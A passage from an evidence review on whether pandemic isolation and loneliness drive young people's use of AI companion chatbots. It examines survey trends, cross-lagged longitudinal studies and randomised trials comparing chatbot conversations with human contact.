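The evidence for social anxiety is weaker. Kim and colleagues measured general worry and tension rather than fear of being judged, so their anxiety result doesn't show whether socially anxious adolescents prefer a warm chatbot. The 2026 review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found only three studies that treated problematic AI use as a matter of emotional attachment. Two of them linked it to loneliness, one to social anxiety and one to anxious attachment.

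To separate these causes, researchers would have to measure all three in the same adolescents and analyse them together. If attachment anxiety mattered most, the girl with the boyfriend could be more drawn to a warm chatbot than a classmate with no friends, and researchers who asked only about loneliness or number of friends would miss her.

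## Whether pandemic isolation created the demand

There is reasonable evidence that pandemic lockdowns made people lonelier, at least for a while, but much weaker evidence that this is why so many teenagers now talk to chatbots. The proposed explanation is that children lost touch with their friends when schools closed in 2020, and that a lonelier generation later turned to AI companions. This requires that lockdowns made young people lonelier, that the loneliness lasted until capable chatbots arrived, and that the young people whom lockdowns isolated most are now more likely than others to use one.

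### Loneliness was already rising

Every few years, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds around the world in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) and asks whether they feel lonely at school. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (2021) analysed the answers of about a million students in 37 countries. School loneliness rose between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of them, and the share of students with elevated loneliness nearly doubled. Loneliness was higher when more students had smartphones and used the internet more, though the researchers accept that this doesn't prove cause.

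Loneliness rose more slowly among young adults, and the rise began earlier. Ruhr University Bochum's *Loneliness among emerging adults increased slightly* (2021) summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) covering 1976 to 2019. Scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale rose by 0.56 standard deviations over those 43 years, an increase that the lead researcher, Susanne Bücker, called relatively small.

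Young people were also seeing less of each other. The Star's *Young and old are feeling alone* (2025) reports that the share of people aged 16 to 24 in OECD countries who had daily contact with friends fell by nine percentage points between 2006 and 2015, then from 44% to 36% between 2015 and 2022. That is about one point a year in both periods, so the decline was not much faster in the years that include the pandemic. According to a figure cited in *The teen loneliness machine* (Pandey, 2025), Americans aged 15 to 24 spend 35% less time socialising face to face than people their age did 20 years ago.

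Peng and Bauldry (2025), in *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, found a similar pattern in time diaries from 240,576 Americans aged 15 to 79. Between 2003 and 2022, time spent alone outside work rose from 268 to 312 minutes a day for men and from 282 to 297 for women. The increase sped up slightly around 2013 or 2014, years before COVID-19.

### What lockdowns changed

*One year on* (Knox, Karantzas and colleagues, 2022) pooled 33 studies from the first year of the pandemic, with 131,844 participants. Social restrictions were associated with an increase in loneliness of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.52). If 20% of people counted as lonely beforehand and scores were normally distributed, that increase would raise the share to about 29%, or to 22% and 37% at the ends of the interval.

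Psychologists usually call an effect of this size small, but it equals more than 20 years of the earlier rise among young adults and would have been a serious change if it had lasted.

It is less clear how far this average applies to children. *Loneliness and Well-Being in Children and Adolescents during the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the pooled evidence on the prevalence of loneliness came largely from adults. In *The CLoCk study*, 31,016 children and young people in England compared their loneliness during the pandemic with what they remembered from before it. Most (63.7%) reported no change, 17.4% were lonelier and 18.9% were less lonely. Staying at home may have been a relief for some children with no friends at school. But these comparisons rely on memory, which is less reliable than a measurement taken in 2019, particularly if lonely children remember earlier years as worse than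 they were.

An average near zero can also include children who did badly. For *Identifying characteristics of adolescents with persistent loneliness during COVID‐19*, Riddleston, Shukla and colleagues surveyed adolescents in several countries eight times. The adolescents' experiences varied widely, and for a substantial group, loneliness stayed high or kept increasing. Girls and older adolescents were at higher risk of this.

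Lockdowns may have increased isolation more than loneliness. *Self-isolation of adolescents after Covid-19 pandemic between social withdrawal and Hikikomori risk* compared surveys of Italian adolescents from 2019 and 2022. The share who never met their friends rose from 5.6% to 9.7%, and the share who spent leisure time with friends in person fell from 79.6% to 65.6%. Yet the share worried about a lack of sincere relationships barely changed. The share who spent leisure time with friends online rose from 28.4% to 38.1%, which may have helped keep that worry from growing.

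### Whether the loneliness lasted

Loneliness rose more among people aged 16 to 24 than in any other age group between 2018 and 2022, according to the OECD, which describes the pandemic as "possibly compounding a longer-term trend". The OECD's *Inequalities in social connections* found that this age group was still less lonely than older people in data mostly from 2022 and 2023.

The eight-country survey that Parker reported found the opposite pattern, with nearly half of people aged 18 to 24 lonely compared with about 30% of those aged 55 or older. Five of the countries, including India and Nigeria, are outside the OECD, which may explain part of the difference. The results came out in 2026, but the researchers collected the data between November 2023 and February 2024, so the results don't show how lonely young adults are now.

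The most recent international figures for teenagers are encouraging. The table compares OECD averages from PISA's 2022 survey, reported in Sul Informação's *Um em cada dez alunos portugueses sente-se sozinho na escola* (2023), with those for 2025, from the OECD's *Student attitudes towards learning*. The 2025 figures in the first two rows are calculated from the share of students who disagreed.

| 15-year-olds who | 2022 | 2025 |
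|---|---|---|
| Feel lonely at school | 16% | 13% |
| Feel left out at school | 17% | 15% |
| Make friends easily at school | 76% | 80% |
| Feel they belong at school | 75% | 76% |

School loneliness fell between 2022 and 2025 in 48 of the participating countries and regions. Chatbots spread rapidly over the same period, so rising loneliness at school can't explain their growth. The students tested in 2025 were about 10 when lockdowns began, while those tested in 2022 were about 13. Any lasting harm to the younger group wasn't large enough to make them lonelier at school than the older group.

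PISA's questions cover only school, though, so they may miss students who are lonely elsewhere. OECD's *Executive Summary* also advises particular caution with the American questionnaire results because of gaps in who was covered. This matters because many surveys of AI companions are American. In Axios' *More than a third of young people say loneliness disrupts daily life*, 35% of 1,304 Americans aged 13 to 24 said loneliness disrupts their daily life, but a single survey can't show whether that share has changed since lockdown.

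Changes in young people's wellbeing have differed by region, which isn't what a worldwide shock would suggest. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compared how people rated their lives in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Ratings by people under 25 fell both in absolute terms and relative to older adults only in Western Europe and in a group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Youth wellbeing was high in Latin American countries, yet Brazilian teenagers socialised with chatbots more than American or French teenagers did in the survey by Bickham and colleagues. Life ratings don't measure loneliness, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that unhappier generations use companions more.

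### Replika in 2020

The best evidence that lockdowns created demand for AI companions is Replika's growth in April 2020. *Riding out quarantine with a chatbot friend* (2020), a New York Times article, reported that half a million people downloaded Replika that month, its largest monthly gain in three years, and that traffic nearly doubled. Co-founder Eugenia Kuyda said people from countries such as France and Italy were using it even though it worked only in English, according to the Mossel Bay Advertiser.

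One new Replika user was Libby Francola, a 32-year-old in Houston who felt she had nobody to talk to. She had also just split up with her boyfriend, so even in her case the pandemic was only part of the reason she started using it. Others may have downloaded it because they were bored at home, which would fit the ordinary-use view.

Replika had attracted many users before lockdown. *Not quite human* (Whitehead, 2020), first published that February, put Replika's downloads at more than two million and described digital companions as replacing best friends for many young people. A few months later, the Mossel Bay Advertiser reported more than seven million downloads. The two totals probably don't count the same thing, because an app whose best month brought half a million downloads couldn't have gained five million in one spring. If seven million is right, April's downloads were only about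 7% of the total.

The download figures don't show how many new users were teenagers, and the users the New York Times interviewed were adults. The figures also don't show how many people kept using the app after restrictions ended. The newspaper reported hundreds of thousands of regular users, which is a small number by today's standards.

Mass adoption came later. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and Snapchat added My AI in 2023. By then, schools in most countries had been open again for at least a year. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries now use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. A child who was lonely in the spring of 2020 would have had to stay lonely for more than two years for that loneliness to lead them to most of today's chatbots.

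### How old today's users were

Respondents to Gallup's 2026 survey, aged 15 to 22, were about 8 to 16 when lockdowns began. Someone who was 13 in 2026 was 6 or 7 then. The youngest children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey were 9, so they were 3 in March 2020 and had not yet started school.

Lockdown could still have had a lasting effect on children of these ages. A seven-year-old who missed a year of playing with other children might find it harder to make friends at thirteen. But she has since had several years of ordinary school, and the effect would have to have lasted through them. Older adolescents, whom Riddleston and colleagues found to be at higher risk of persistent loneliness, are now mostly adults. Someone who was 17 in 2020 is 23 in 2026, too old for the surveys of teenagers that prompted much of the concern.

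In Elon University's poll, Americans aged 18 to 29 were no more likely to use AI companions than those aged 30 to 49. The younger group were about 12 to 23 in spring 2020, and the older group about 24 to 43. If losing school or university friendships had created the demand, the younger group should be much more likely to use companions. However, the poll used a broad definition of companion use, which could hide a difference in who seeks comfort, and lockdowns isolated adults too.

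Claims about a "lockdown generation" are hard to test because age, birth year and survey date are tied together. Everyone who was 15 in 2025 was born in 2009 or 2010, so their answers could reflect being 15, living in 2025 or having been in primary school during lockdown. Peng and Bauldry found some sign in time diaries that the youngest generations spend more time alone, but considered it inconclusive because they couldn't fully separate generation from age.

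The evidence lacks a direct test, which would measure how isolated each child was in 2020 and then find out whether the most isolated became more likely to use AI companions. The Danish, Chinese and Czech surveys can't do this, because students answered each one only once. The Danish survey, for example, can't show whether a lonely student became lonely before, during or after lockdown.

### Why use grew when it did

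Loneliness can help explain who uses AI companions without explaining why use grew. Suppose that lockdowns permanently raised the share of young people who are lonely from 20% to 29%, and that lonely people are 1.7 times as likely as others to talk to AI as a friend (the Czech ratio for low self-esteem). The number of users would be only about 6% higher than without lockdowns. With the ratio of 4.7 from the American question about whom children would talk to first, it would be about a fifth higher. Neither increase is large enough to explain how companions grew from a niche app to something that a large share of teenagers have tried.

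Better models are an obvious possible cause of the demand, but people will talk to a fairly crude chatbot if it is easy to reach. In 2020 Replika often repeated itself and sometimes produced nonsense, and some experts told the New York Times that a completely convincing chatbot was five to ten years away. Yet Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot developed by Microsoft, had already talked with more than 660 million people, according to Inquirer Technology's *Getting by in the pandemic with help from (virtual) friends*.

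Replika's text chat was already free in 2020, so price explains less than it might seem to. But teenagers no longer have to look for a companion. A boy who uses ChatGPT for his history essay can tell it about an argument with his father without installing anything, and My AI appears in the app where he messages his friends. This fits the Chinese finding that companion use was much more closely associated with using chatbots for learning than with loneliness.

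The long decline in time with friends could have made teenagers more receptive to AI companions. It is a better explanation than lockdown in one respect, because it started earlier and affects children who barely remember 2020. But a gradual decline can't by itself explain a sudden increase in demand after 2022. Lockdowns might also have contributed by getting children used to socialising on a screen, whether or not they were lonely.

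Several kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- **Earlier studies of the same children.** Researchers who measured children's loneliness in 2019 and 2020 could ask them now about chatbots. If lockdown mattered, those whose loneliness rose most should use companions more, even compared with others who were equally lonely in 2019.
- **School closures.** Some districts kept schools shut for much longer than their neighbours. Companion use should be higher among children from those districts if lost time with classmates created the demand.
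- **Replika's monthly records.** Downloads by country and age from 2020 to 2023 would show whether use rose and fell with local restrictions, or jumped when the model improved.
- **Changes in access.** If My AI's arrival increased companion use among Snapchat users but not among similar teenagers without the app, that would be evidence for convenience.
- **Later generations at the same age.** People who turn 15 in 2031 were about 4 in 2020. If they use companions as much as 15-year-olds do now, missing school during lockdown can't be the main reason.

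## Whether loneliness comes before companion use or after it

Researchers who survey the same people several times can check whether loneliness tends to come before companion use, after it, or both. Among adults, lonelier people seem to later use chatbots more for company. The evidence that using chatbots makes people lonelier later is weaker, and there is very little evidence on either question for under-18s.

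### How a cross-lagged model works

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 students in September and again in March, asking each time how lonely they are and how often they talk to a chatbot for company. The students who were lonelier in September are heavier users in March. This doesn't show that loneliness came first, because many of them were probably heavy users in September too, and people tend to keep their habits.

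A cross-lagged model deals with this by comparing students who started at the same level. Take the students who talked to a chatbot about once a week in September. If the lonely ones do so twice a week by March and the others still do so once, loneliness predicts an increase in use. Researchers can also compare students who were equally lonely in September and check whether the heavier users are lonelier by March. In practice, two equations cover the whole sample at once:

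- March use = a × September use + b × September loneliness + other influences
- March loneliness = c × September loneliness + d × September use + other influences

The numbers a and c measure how stable people's loneliness and companion use are over time. The method gets its name from b and d, which cross from one variable to a later value of the other. The compensation hypothesis predicts that b is positive. The value of d should be positive if displacement makes people lonelier and negative if chatbots work as a bridge to other people. If the scores are standardised and b is 0.10, a student who is one standard deviation lonelier in September than another with the same use will, on average, score 0.10 standard deviations higher on use in March.

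The time between surveys also matters. A girl might open Character.AI the evening after a row with her friends and make up with them by the weekend, and surveys six months apart would miss this.

### Differences between people and changes within them

A basic cross-lagged model can produce positive values for both b and d even if loneliness and chatbot use have no effect on each other. Shy students, for example, might be lonelier than their classmates and talk to chatbots more all year. Controlling for September loneliness doesn't fully remove this lasting difference, because a student's answers partly depend on what sort of week she has had. Her chatbot use therefore provides extra information about how shy she is, which helps predict her loneliness in March.

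The false result can be as large as many real ones. Suppose that half the variation in each score comes from lasting differences between students and half from passing circumstances. If the lasting parts of loneliness and use correlate at 0.4, the scores will correlate at 0.2, close to the 0.19 that Lai and colleagues found among Chinese students. The model's estimates of b and d would then both be about 0.10, and with 1,000 students both would be statistically significant.

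Researchers can avoid this problem with a random-intercept model, which estimates each person's usual level of loneliness and use. They can then test whether people who are lonelier than is usual for them later use chatbots more than they usually do. The model generally requires at least three surveys.

If a girl is thinking of using Replika every night, her parents want to know whether she will become lonelier than she is now. Finding that nightly users are lonelier than other girls doesn't answer that question. A random-intercept model comes closer because it separates changes within each person from stable differences between people, but it can't rule out an event that affects both companion use and loneliness, such as a change of school.

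### The 12-month study of adults

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) by surveying adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Their average age was 40, so most were much older than the young people this debate is usually about.

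Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use included regular conversation and companionship, but also advice on life decisions, so asking ChatGPT whether to take a new job would count. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. Their results depended partly on which measure they used.

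| Direction | Emotional isolation | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Lonelier or less connected people later used chatbots more | Yes | Yes |
| People who used chatbots more later felt lonelier or less connected | Yes | No significant effect |

Dunn's plausible explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of social connection is a stable part of people's self-image, so a few months of chatting wouldn't be expected to change it. But Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, and a result that appears with only one of two measures is more likely to be a fluke.

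Lasting differences between people could also produce this pattern. A single question is a noisy measure of loneliness, so controlling for it removes less of the lasting difference than a steadier measure would. If 80% of the variation in loneliness were lasting in the example of the shy students, instead of half, the false path from use to later loneliness would shrink to about 0.05, and the one from loneliness to later use would grow to about 0.14. However, Folk and Dunn write that "increased" use predicted "increased" loneliness, which suggests that they compared each person with their own usual levels. If they did, lasting differences aren't the explanation.

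Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up with a partner or becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more. This is slight evidence against the compensation hypothesis, since a breakup is an obvious reason to want company. But few people break up in any four-month period, and an indirect effect of breakups on chatbot use, through lower connection, would be hard to detect.

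*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the study did not compare chatbot use with a non-AI activity. Lonely people might also watch more television and feel more isolated after months of it, so the result could be due to spending evenings alone rather than to using chatbots.

Neither the abstract nor Hedrih's article gives effect sizes. Dunn said she would expect the changes to be "relatively subtle". The study tested how much people used chatbots rather than whether they started, so it better supports the claim that loneliness leads to more use than the claim that it leads people to try a chatbot.

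### Feeling supported by a chatbot

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) followed a much younger group of 1,200 students, aged 17 to 24, at four colleges in the Chinese provinces of Jiangxi and Guangdong. They answered three surveys about eight weeks apart, and all of them had recently used an AI chat tool such as ChatGPT, Doubao or DeepSeek.

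Hu measured how much support students felt they got from chatbots, rather than how much they used them for company. One of the 20 statements was "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for." Others covered practical help and information, so a student could score highly because DeepSeek explained engineering problems well.

The table shows standardised coefficients, and a negative number means that a higher score predicted a lower one later.

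| Path | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI support to later loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| AI support to later social anxiety | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety to later loneliness | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Students who felt more supported by AI were less lonely eight weeks later, at least in the second half of the term, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people. Social anxiety in turn predicted more loneliness, though this indirect path from AI support to loneliness was small (0.04).

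The effects are small in practical terms. A student one standard deviation higher in AI support at the second survey scored 0.92 points lower on loneliness at the third, on a scale from 8 to 32. Changing one of the eight answers from "sometimes" to "rarely" would lower the score by one point. A student one standard deviation higher in social anxiety scored 1.30 points higher on loneliness.

Students who felt more supported by AI tended to be less lonely, but mainly if they already had plenty of support from family and friends (path coefficient −0.29). Among students with little such support, the association was close to zero (−0.02). This resembles the "rich get richer" pattern that Kraut's team found for the early internet, because the students who most needed company seemed to get the least relief from the chatbot.

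Hu tried a random-intercept model, but it didn't produce a stable solution. The results may therefore reflect lasting differences between students, since some may be anxious around people and find chatbots comforting all year. The paths of 0.16 from AI support to social anxiety aren't much larger than the 0.10 that such differences alone produced in the example of the shy students.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The average depression score and the spread of scores barely changed between the second and third surveys (the averages were 12.39 and 12.45), yet the share of students at or above the cutoff of 10 rose from 55% to 73%. Depression was one of Hu's control variables, so a mistake in the depression data could affect the other results. The coefficient linking AI support to lower loneliness also nearly doubled in size, from −0.09 to −0.17, when Hu added the full set of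 controls.

The study does little to test either compensation or displacement. Hu's main results don't include the path from loneliness to later AI support, which compensation predicts. Hu also didn't measure how much time students spent with other people, and says the results can't show whether AI replaced real relationships.

### Users who say that AI has replaced people

Xiao's survey of 843 Chinese users of companion apps, aged 18 to 29, measured displacement by having participants rate how far they agreed with several statements, including that frequent chatting with AI had led them to plan fewer meetings in person. Those who used AI more for company agreed more with these statements (a correlation of 0.44), and those who agreed more were lonelier (0.36).

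Xiao then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Each extra point on the five-point scale of companion use was associated with 0.254 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. About a third of this, 0.085 points, ran through displacement. That part was larger among people who define themselves more by their close relationships, and it wasn't significant among those who do so least.

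In Xiao's model, chatting with an AI companion reduces time with friends, and the loss of friends causes loneliness. But Xiao surveyed everyone only once, so this order comes from the theory rather than the data. A boy who was already lonely might turn to a chatbot, notice that he never sees anyone and blame the chatbot, and his answers would also fit the model.

The question's wording also produces part of the result, as Xiao acknowledges. Someone who rarely chats with AI is unlikely to agree that they see less of their friends "because I often chat with AI". When Xiao instead asked how often people met friends or family in person, the links were much weaker. Heavier companion users met people slightly less often (−0.11), and people who met others less often were only slightly lonelier (−0.09). If lost contact were the main reason heavy users are lonely, these correlations would probably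 be stronger.

Since all the participants were users, the survey also can't show whether lonely people are more likely to become users. It is useful evidence that some young adults feel AI has taken time from their friendships, but it can't show whether they are right.

*Living with AI Companions* followed users over time but had a similar problem. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, with a median age of 27, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later wellbeing (−0.03) after the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. More intensive use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing in that same survey. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they couldn't test whether it had fallen.

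The study is more informative about how use develops. People who used chatbots more heavily at the start used them more for companionship a year later (0.32), even compared with people who had been equally likely to name companionship as their main use. This fits the idea that some people start chatting for fun and only later come to rely on the chatbot for company. The study didn't test, in its main models, whether unhappy or lonely people were more likely to do this.

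### Under-18s

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes longitudinal evidence on adolescents as "especially limited". Its discussion of mood and anxiety cites one such study, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents (average age 13) in the spring and autumn of 2022.

Adolescents with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent on AI by autumn, but those who were dependent on AI in spring didn't become more anxious or depressed. Using AI to escape from problems and to find social contact helped to explain the link between distress and later dependence, while using it for entertainment did not. This fits Kardefelt-Winther's broad version of compensation, in which people go online to cope with many kinds of difficulties.

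But the study is a poor guide to today's AI companions. Its definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri as well as chatbots and social robots, and the surveys took place mostly or entirely before ChatGPT's release. Asking Siri for a joke at 13 in 2022 was very different from confiding in a Character.AI persona now. The study also tested anxiety and depression rather than loneliness, and two surveys aren't enough to separate lasting differences between adolescents from changes within each one.

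### Whether loneliness and use reinforce each other

The results so far support compensation better than displacement. With each of their loneliness measures, Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people later used chatbots more, and Huang and colleagues found something similar for distress. Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness with only one of their measures, and in Hu's study, feeling supported by AI directly predicted less loneliness.

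Even if chatbot use reliably predicted later loneliness, that wouldn't show that chatbots were displacing contact with friends. A man might see his friends as often as before but find them disappointing compared with a chatbot that never interrupts or forgets what he said. None of these studies tracked whether people saw their friends less, or confided in them less, after their chatbot use rose.

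If both of Folk and Dunn's paths are real, loneliness could lead people to use chatbots, which could make them lonelier and lead them to use chatbots even more. The results are consistent with such a loop but don't show one, because loneliness might drive some people to chatbots while chatbots make others lonelier. To show a loop, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find that they became lonelier, then used chatbots more, then became lonelier still.

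A loop might also make little difference. Suppose a girl's loneliness jumps by one standard deviation when her best friend moves away, and 60% of any unusual loneliness or chatbot use remains after four months. With no loop, she would be 0.22 standard deviations lonelier than usual after a year. If loneliness and use also raised each other, the figure would be 0.23 with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.29 with coefficients of 0.20. She mostly recovers in each case, only slightly more slowly with the loop.

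Her loneliness would stop fading altogether only if both coefficients were about 0.4, more than twice as large as any path from AI support in Hu's main model. But those paths are averages, and the links could be much stronger for a few people, such as the teenager on Reddit who gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people.

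## Whether AI companions replace human contact or lead back to it

Chatting with an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a short time, but most trials lasting two weeks or more have found no lasting benefit. The best evidence that AI companions replace human contact comes from a trial in which people gave up AI and then saw more of others, though most of them had used it for work rather than companionship. No study has properly tested whether AI companions lead people back to human contact.

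Researchers assigned people to groups at random in the main trials, which avoids the chief problem with the surveys.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had adults spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
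| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI companion they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's measured effect on loneliness depends on the comparison group. For the same 54 people having the same conversations, the chatbot lowered loneliness by about 12 points compared with doing nothing and about 4 points compared with YouTube, but made no difference compared with a stranger.

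The comparison with sitting alone without a phone makes the companion look more effective, because sitting alone made people lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the companion worked better than YouTube because loneliness fell significantly in the companion group but not in the YouTube group. Judging by the published figures, though, the difference between the two falls wouldn't be significant. The comparison with a stranger is also imprecise, since the groups were so small that either the companion or the stranger could really have been several points better.

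Another of their experiments shows that relief from loneliness depends on how the chatbot responds. They gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among those who chatted with a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who used an unemotional assistant. It didn't fall among those whose chatbot only helped with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25).

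Asking people about loneliness twice in 20 minutes might lead them to guess what the researchers hoped to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked about loneliness only after the chat. Those who had used the companion scored 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot. This avoids the first problem, but the comparison group had spent 15 minutes with software that refused almost every request, which could have made them feel a bit worse.

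### The next day

The same team also ran a week-long experiment. One group of 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day, and a control group of 362 only reported once a day how lonely they felt. In the chatbot group, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it.

The control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have credited the chatbot with this decline.

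The gap between the groups didn't widen over the week, as it should have if the benefits had built up. After chatting, the chatbot group scored 4.2 points lower than the control group on both the second and fifth days. The published coefficients also imply that the control group averaged about 36 over the week, almost the same as the chatbot users' average before they chatted. By the time users came back for their next session, they seem to have been about as lonely as people who hadn't chatted.

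The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for the period just after a conversation. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas himself now describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could reduce loneliness for longer. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to three groups for two weeks. One group texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know. Another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All the students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

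Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in the chatbot group, which did no better than the journal writers. Li had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a fellow student would.

Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain the result.

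Li thinks what's missing may be the chance to give support as well as receive it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner. This fits Li's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't vary how much support students could give.

More ordinary explanations are also possible. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student, unlike Sam, can suggest lunch or a study group. De Freitas also points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, a chatbot with a better memory might have done better.

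The advantage of human contact may take time to appear, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that 15 minutes with a chatbot helps as much as 15 minutes with a stranger. People won't become friends with a stranger they talk to only once, but they might with one who texts them every day for two weeks.

### Why the relief can fade

People can feel less lonely right after a chat and still be just as lonely two weeks later. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, while Li and Dunn's students answered questions about loneliness on day 15, whether or not they had just been chatting. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after the interaction.

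Suppose a girl has nobody to sit with at lunch. That evening she tells Replika about it, and for an hour she feels that somebody understands. The next day she still has nobody to sit with, and that won't change unless something about the chat changes what she does at lunch. An hour of feeling better on a bad night matters, but an app's ratings and users' moods after a session are poor guides to whether it reduces loneliness.

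The appeal of a warm chatbot may also wear off. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to make it friendlier or colder by set amounts. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

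Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Most of the increase came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose daily access. People felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, particularly by the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use had "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health".

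Guingrich and Graziano also found no lasting benefit in their 21-day comparison of Replika with word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished spent at least ten minutes a day on their task, six or seven days a week. The groups did not differ significantly at any point in loneliness or in "social health", which was measured with questions such as whether people were happy with their friendships.

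Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone. But with only 155 people, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and most effects reported in this field are smaller. The trial is therefore better evidence that three weeks of using Replika has no large effect on people's social lives than that it has no effect at all.

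Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and reached a similar view. They found good evidence that therapeutic chatbots, which deliver structured mental health programmes, can reduce symptoms in the short term, but described the evidence that companions reduce loneliness in the long term as "emerging".

### Time with other people

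A direct test of displacement has to measure contact with people as well as loneliness, and only two of these trials did so.

The first was a joint trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person one of three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people.

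This pattern would appear if chatbots displaced human contact but also relieved the resulting loneliness. But all nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In a randomised trial, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. Participants chose how long to chat, so this result is a correlation, though news reports of the trial can make it sound like an effect of heavy use.

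Even the comparisons between the nine groups are less clear than they seem. People with a voice chatbot were less lonely at the end than those who typed, but only after the researchers adjusted for daily use. The voices led people to chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 by text). Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of assigning people at random.

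Participants in the trial also chatted very little. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks, which is too little to replace much time with friends. If displacement happens to teenagers who spend three hours a night on Character.AI, trials like this one would not detect it.

The second trial instead had people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and the other 319 for one day, and used software to block more than 30 AI assistants. Kraut, who had reported the "internet paradox" in Pittsburgh nearly 30 years earlier, was one of the researchers.

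The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
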